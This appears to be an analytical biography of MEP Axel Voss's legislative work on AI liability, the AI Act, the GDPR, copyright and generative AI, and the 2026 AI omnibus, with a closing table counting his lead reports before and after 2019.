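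The first was civil liability, or who pays when an AI system causes harm. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot may be unable to prove whether the manufacturer, the software company or the owner made a mistake. Voss was rapporteur for an own-initiative report that asked the Commission to propose a law and included a draft. Under his draft, the operator of a high-risk system would have to carry insurance and pay up to €2 million for death or injury, even if it had taken every care. The operator of any other system could avoid paying by showing that it had been careful.

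Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The Commission took almost two years to propose a law, and its proposal was much more cautious.

### AIDA and the AI Act

Voss was the rapporteur of AIDA, Parliament's special committee on AI, from 2020 to 2022, according to the EDPS's profile of him. The committee could study AI and make recommendations but could not amend laws. In its final report, Voss warned that the EU was losing the global race for AI and asked for more investment, better access to data and rules aimed at risky uses rather than at the technology as a whole. Parliament adopted the report on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The report came too late to shape the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which was already a year old.

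The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Voss wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion on it, a set of suggested amendments for the two committees in charge, and was the EPP Group's shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee. Parliament's rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Digital SME, an association of small technology firms, wrongly calls Voss "Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act" in its biography of him.

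Voss wanted lighter duties for small firms and a narrower definition of AI, close to the one used by the OECD. The final law's definition is very similar to the OECD's. His group, the EPP Group, also wanted to let the police use live facial recognition in a few cases, such as a search for a missing child. Parliament voted for a complete ban in June 2023, but the governments insisted on exceptions, and the law that passed in 2024 was closer to the EPP Group's position than to Parliament's. It is difficult to say how much Voss influenced the outcome, because most governments wanted the same things.

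### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive in September 2022, and Voss became Parliament's rapporteur. The proposal included neither the automatic liability for high-risk systems nor the compulsory insurance he had asked for. Victims would still have to show fault, but a court could order a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault had led to the harm.

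Work on the directive stalled while Parliament and the governments finished the AI Act and a new law on defective products, which covers software. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. Industry groups had argued that the other two laws were enough. Their argument is fairly convincing for physical injuries, but less so for a job applicant whom a biased program wrongly rejects, because the product law does not cover that kind of loss. The applicant has to rely on national law and may struggle to find out how the program reached its decision.

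Voss immediately objected to the withdrawal, blaming pressure from industry and warning that it would mainly benefit large technology companies. In his explanatory statement to the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), he blamed a lack of long-term vision and called the withdrawal "probably legally dubious", without explaining why. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission may withdraw a proposal if it gives good reasons, so a legal challenge would probably have been difficult. Because of the withdrawal, Voss's roughly five years of work on AI liability produced no law.

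### Proposals to reform the GDPR

Voss had wanted lighter data protection duties for small organisations since the original GDPR negotiations. In May 2021 he published a paper calling for a second version of the regulation, arguing that the first was poorly suited to AI and other data-intensive technologies.

In 2025 Voss proposed three levels of data protection duties. Clubs and small firms with data on fewer than 100,000 people, none of it sensitive, would have only basic duties. Most other organisations would keep roughly the present rules. Companies that hold data on more than 10 million people, or earn most of their income from personalised advertising, would face stricter rules and outside audits. This answers the old objection to exemptions based on staff numbers, since a firm with few staff but a huge number of users would fall into the strictest group.

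Digital rights groups opposed reopening the GDPR at all. In May 2025, EDRi and more than 100 other organisations and experts warned the Commission that even small changes would invite lobbyists and governments to weaken the basic rights in it. They thought the main problem was poor enforcement. Basing duties on the number of people whose data is processed also has a practical problem. The GDPR's list of sensitive data does not include location, so an app that tracks 50,000 people all day might qualify for the lightest duties.

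In May 2025 the Commission proposed a wider exemption from record-keeping, still based mainly on staff numbers, and did not take up the three levels. Voss had a more direct role in a separate law on how national data protection authorities handle cross-border complaints. He became the EPP Group's shadow rapporteur for it in September 2024, according to MP of the Week, and the EU adopted the law in 2025. It sets deadlines for the authorities but does not change companies' duties under the GDPR.

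### Copyright and generative AI

AI companies copy enormous numbers of texts, pictures and songs to train generative models. In Europe they mostly rely on the text and data mining exception in the 2019 copyright directive, which allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis unless the rights holder has opted out. For material on the open internet, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

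Voss had steered that exception through Parliament. In his explanatory statement he argued that legislators had not written it for the mass use of protected works by generative AI, especially where the result competes with the originals. His account of their intent is plausible, since few politicians had heard of such models in early 2019. It is less certain that the exception legally excludes this use, because the AI Act, which Voss also helped to negotiate, requires developers to respect opt-outs made under the same exception.

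He was rapporteur for an own-initiative report on the problem. MP of the Week lists 29 meetings he declared on it between November 2024 and November 2025. Two were large gatherings with around a hundred organisations each, including Google, Meta and Anthropic. Of the other 27, about 20 were with rights holders (publishers, broadcasters, and music, film and authors' groups) and five were with OpenAI or technology associations.

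The report's main requests were:

- AI companies should disclose each protected work they have used. An intermediary such as the EU's intellectual property office could check the information and tell rights holders.
- If a company does not disclose this, the law should presume that it used the work. The company could still prove otherwise, but would have to pay the rights holder's legal costs if it lost.
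- EU copyright law should apply to every model on the EU market, even if the company trained it elsewhere. Models that break the rules should stay off the market.
- The intellectual property office should keep a register of opt-outs and support voluntary licensing in each sector.
- News publishers should also control the use of their articles when a chatbot looks them up to answer a question. The Commission should consider compensation where AI services take away their readers and revenue.

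The presumption is probably the most important of these. A novelist who suspects a company trained its model on her books usually cannot see the training data, so she has to hope the model reproduces a recognisable passage. Under the presumption, a company that kept its data secret would have to prove that her books were not in it.

Parliament did not adopt Voss's most radical proposal, an immediate fee of 5 to 7% of AI companies' global turnover until the EU had proper rules. He made it in his explanatory statement, which members do not vote on. In its resolution, Parliament only asked the Commission to examine payment for past use, and it opposed any system in which a flat-rate payment buys a global licence for training. Rights holders wanted to be able to refuse a licence or negotiate their own price.

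The legal affairs committee backed the report in January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. Henrik Dahl, a Danish member of Voss's group, was one of the three opponents. The full Parliament adopted it on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, European Audiovisual Observatory). The majority was much larger than the one Voss had in 2019, but members were voting on requests to the Commission rather than on a law.

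GESAC, the umbrella body for 32 authors' societies, welcomed the vote in *Plenary vote* (2026), saying that Parliament had recognised the need for fairness, transparency and proper payment. European associations of film directors, screenwriters and audiovisual authors also welcomed it, according to Cineuropa's *The European Parliament sends a clear message*. Cineuropa quoted Voss as saying that clear rules would also give developers "legal certainty about what they can use and how to license it".

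Communia, which campaigns for wider public access to culture and knowledge, disagreed, calling the text incoherent in *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright*. It objected most to the passages on the press, arguing that if news publishers have "full control" over AI training, the data mining exception may no longer cover news at all. The report does combine an opt-out, which lets companies use a work until its owner objects, with demands for prior consent, and it does not make clear when each should apply. Communia also found improvements on the first draft, under which companies could not have rebutted the presumption. Its claim that the report now recognises the exception as covering AI training is less convincing, because the adopted text refers to "ambiguities" in how the directive applies and calls for clarification.

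The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, written between the March vote and early June 2026. It was already reviewing the 2019 directive and promised to "explore the need" for changes, but did not promise a new law. It was finishing a study on a register of opt-outs, one of Voss's main ideas. On disclosure, it pointed to the existing duty to publish a summary of training data, which includes a list of the top 10% of internet domains a company has collected from. This duty helps a large newspaper more than an illustrator with a small website, and it does not require a list of individual works. The Commission also noted that the Court of Justice had yet to rule on how the exception applies to AI.

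National governments added pressure in the autumn. Euronews' *‘Time for action’* (2026) reported on 17 November that Germany and ten other countries wanted the Commission to propose new copyright legislation. By the time culture ministers met in Brussels on 20 November, 14 countries had joined Germany, including France, Poland and Spain, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). They wanted rights holders to be paid fairly and AI companies to keep lawful access to works. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) put the number of countries at 13 on 3 December, but that figure may refer to the signatories of a different appeal.

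Germany also has a plan, which differs from Voss's report. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, it wants AI companies to pay when their systems generate content in the EU, whether or not anyone can recognise a particular work in the result. Rights holders would not have to prove what went into the training data, and it would not matter where the training took place. This is simpler than a presumption that lawyers would have to argue over work by work, but someone would still have to decide how to divide the money. The government had not published the paper by late November. Voss's report helped put payment on the agenda, though it is unclear whether the governments were responding to him or to the same lobbying from their own creative industries.

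### The AI omnibus

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were supposed to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Parliament's rapporteurs for this proposal, the AI omnibus, were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP Group, for the internal market committee and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, for the civil liberties committee. Voss became the EPP Group's shadow rapporteur in the civil liberties committee in February 2026. Some biographies call him rapporteur. The b-future festival in Bonn calls him "the EPP's rapporteur", which is accurate if it is understood to mean rapporteur for his group rather than for Parliament.

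Voss negotiated for more time, lower costs and fewer overlapping rules. A manufacturer of machines that contain AI, for example, may have to follow both the AI Act and the EU's law on machinery. The EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026), published before the committee vote in March, called for the existing industry rules to apply in such cases. It also supported a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people without their consent, as long as the ban did not affect ordinary photo editing or medical uses.

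Parliament and the governments reached an agreement early on 7 May 2026 that included the delay and the ban Voss had wanted. In the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), he praised the "regulatory pause" and said that negotiators had taken care to regulate harmful uses rather than technology as such. He still wanted more done about overlapping rules, and said that the EU should generally avoid adding AI requirements to its laws on particular industries.

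The law took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postponed the duties to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The ban on nudifier apps has applied since 2 December 2026.

The case for a delay was good, since companies can hardly follow standards that do not exist. Digital rights groups objected that people would have to wait longer for protection. Their point is stronger because the Commission had already withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive. Until December 2027, a job applicant wrongly rejected by a program will have neither the AI Act's safeguards for high-risk systems nor the easier route to compensation that Voss had wanted.

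When MP of the Week updated its data in June 2026, it could not match any of Voss's declared meetings to the AI omnibus, and his most recent declared meeting on any subject was from November 2025. He may have met no lobbyists on the file, or he may have declared the meetings late or without a reference number. Missing entries had already been the subject of a complaint in 2023.

### Litigation funding, supply chains and "EU Inc."

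Voss was also rapporteur for a 2022 resolution on litigation funding, in which an investor pays for someone's lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds. He wanted the EU to license and supervise these investors and, in most cases, to guarantee claimants at least 60% of any winnings. Businesses liked the idea because they feared a wave of speculative lawsuits. Critics replied that many people could not afford to sue a large company without an investor. The Commission studied the market but had not proposed a law by the end of 2025.

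Voss was the EPP Group's shadow rapporteur on the directive that makes large companies look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains, and he argued for fewer duties. Lara Wolters, a Dutch Social Democrat, was the rapporteur. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and the Commission proposed to cut it back less than a year later. Voss declared 13 meetings on the proposed cuts in 2025, including with BMW, PepsiCo and Aldi, all as an ordinary member rather than a negotiator.

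His newest role is on "EU Inc.", a proposed European company form. A start-up could choose it instead of a national form from one of the 27 EU countries, and so avoid setting up a new company under different rules each time it expands abroad. Voss had been shadow rapporteur since June 2025 on the report in which Parliament asked for such a form. The b-future biography, which was online in September 2026, lists him as the EPP's rapporteur for the law itself. It uses the same phrase for the AI omnibus, on which he was shadow rapporteur, so he most likely has that role here too. There was no sign of a newer role by early December.

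### Lead reports before and after 2019

Digital SME writes that Voss's focus shifted to digital policy and AI between 2019 and 2024. His reports as lead rapporteur are a reasonable way to check this. The table divides them at the May 2019 election and leaves out routine opinions on the legal basis of a proposal. The titles for the 2019 to 2024 term come from Parltrack's *5 Reports of Axel VOSS*.

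| Period | Digital | Other |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to May 2019 | Data protection (2011); digital contracts, jointly with Evelyne Gebhardt (2019); copyright (2019) | None found |
| Since May 2019 | AI liability (2020); AI in a digital age (2022); virtual worlds (2024); copyright and generative AI (2026) | Litigation funding (2022); deadlines for sustainability reporting standards (2024) |
| **Count** | **7** | **2** |

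Voss led at least three reports before the 2019 election, all on digital policy, and six after it, four of them on digital policy. The AI Liability Directive would have been a fifth, but he never completed a report on it. Digital policy was therefore central to his work well before 2019, and its share of his lead reports has fallen since. The numbers are small, though, and the earlier list may be missing a minor report or two. Counting data protection as a civil liberties subject would also leave two digital reports out of three in the first period, the same share as in the second.

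The count also leaves out the migration, asylum and police work that Bruegel lists for his first term. He moved towards digital law during his second term, with the contracts directive and then copyright. None of his lead reports up to 2019 was mainly about AI, but three of the six since then have been.
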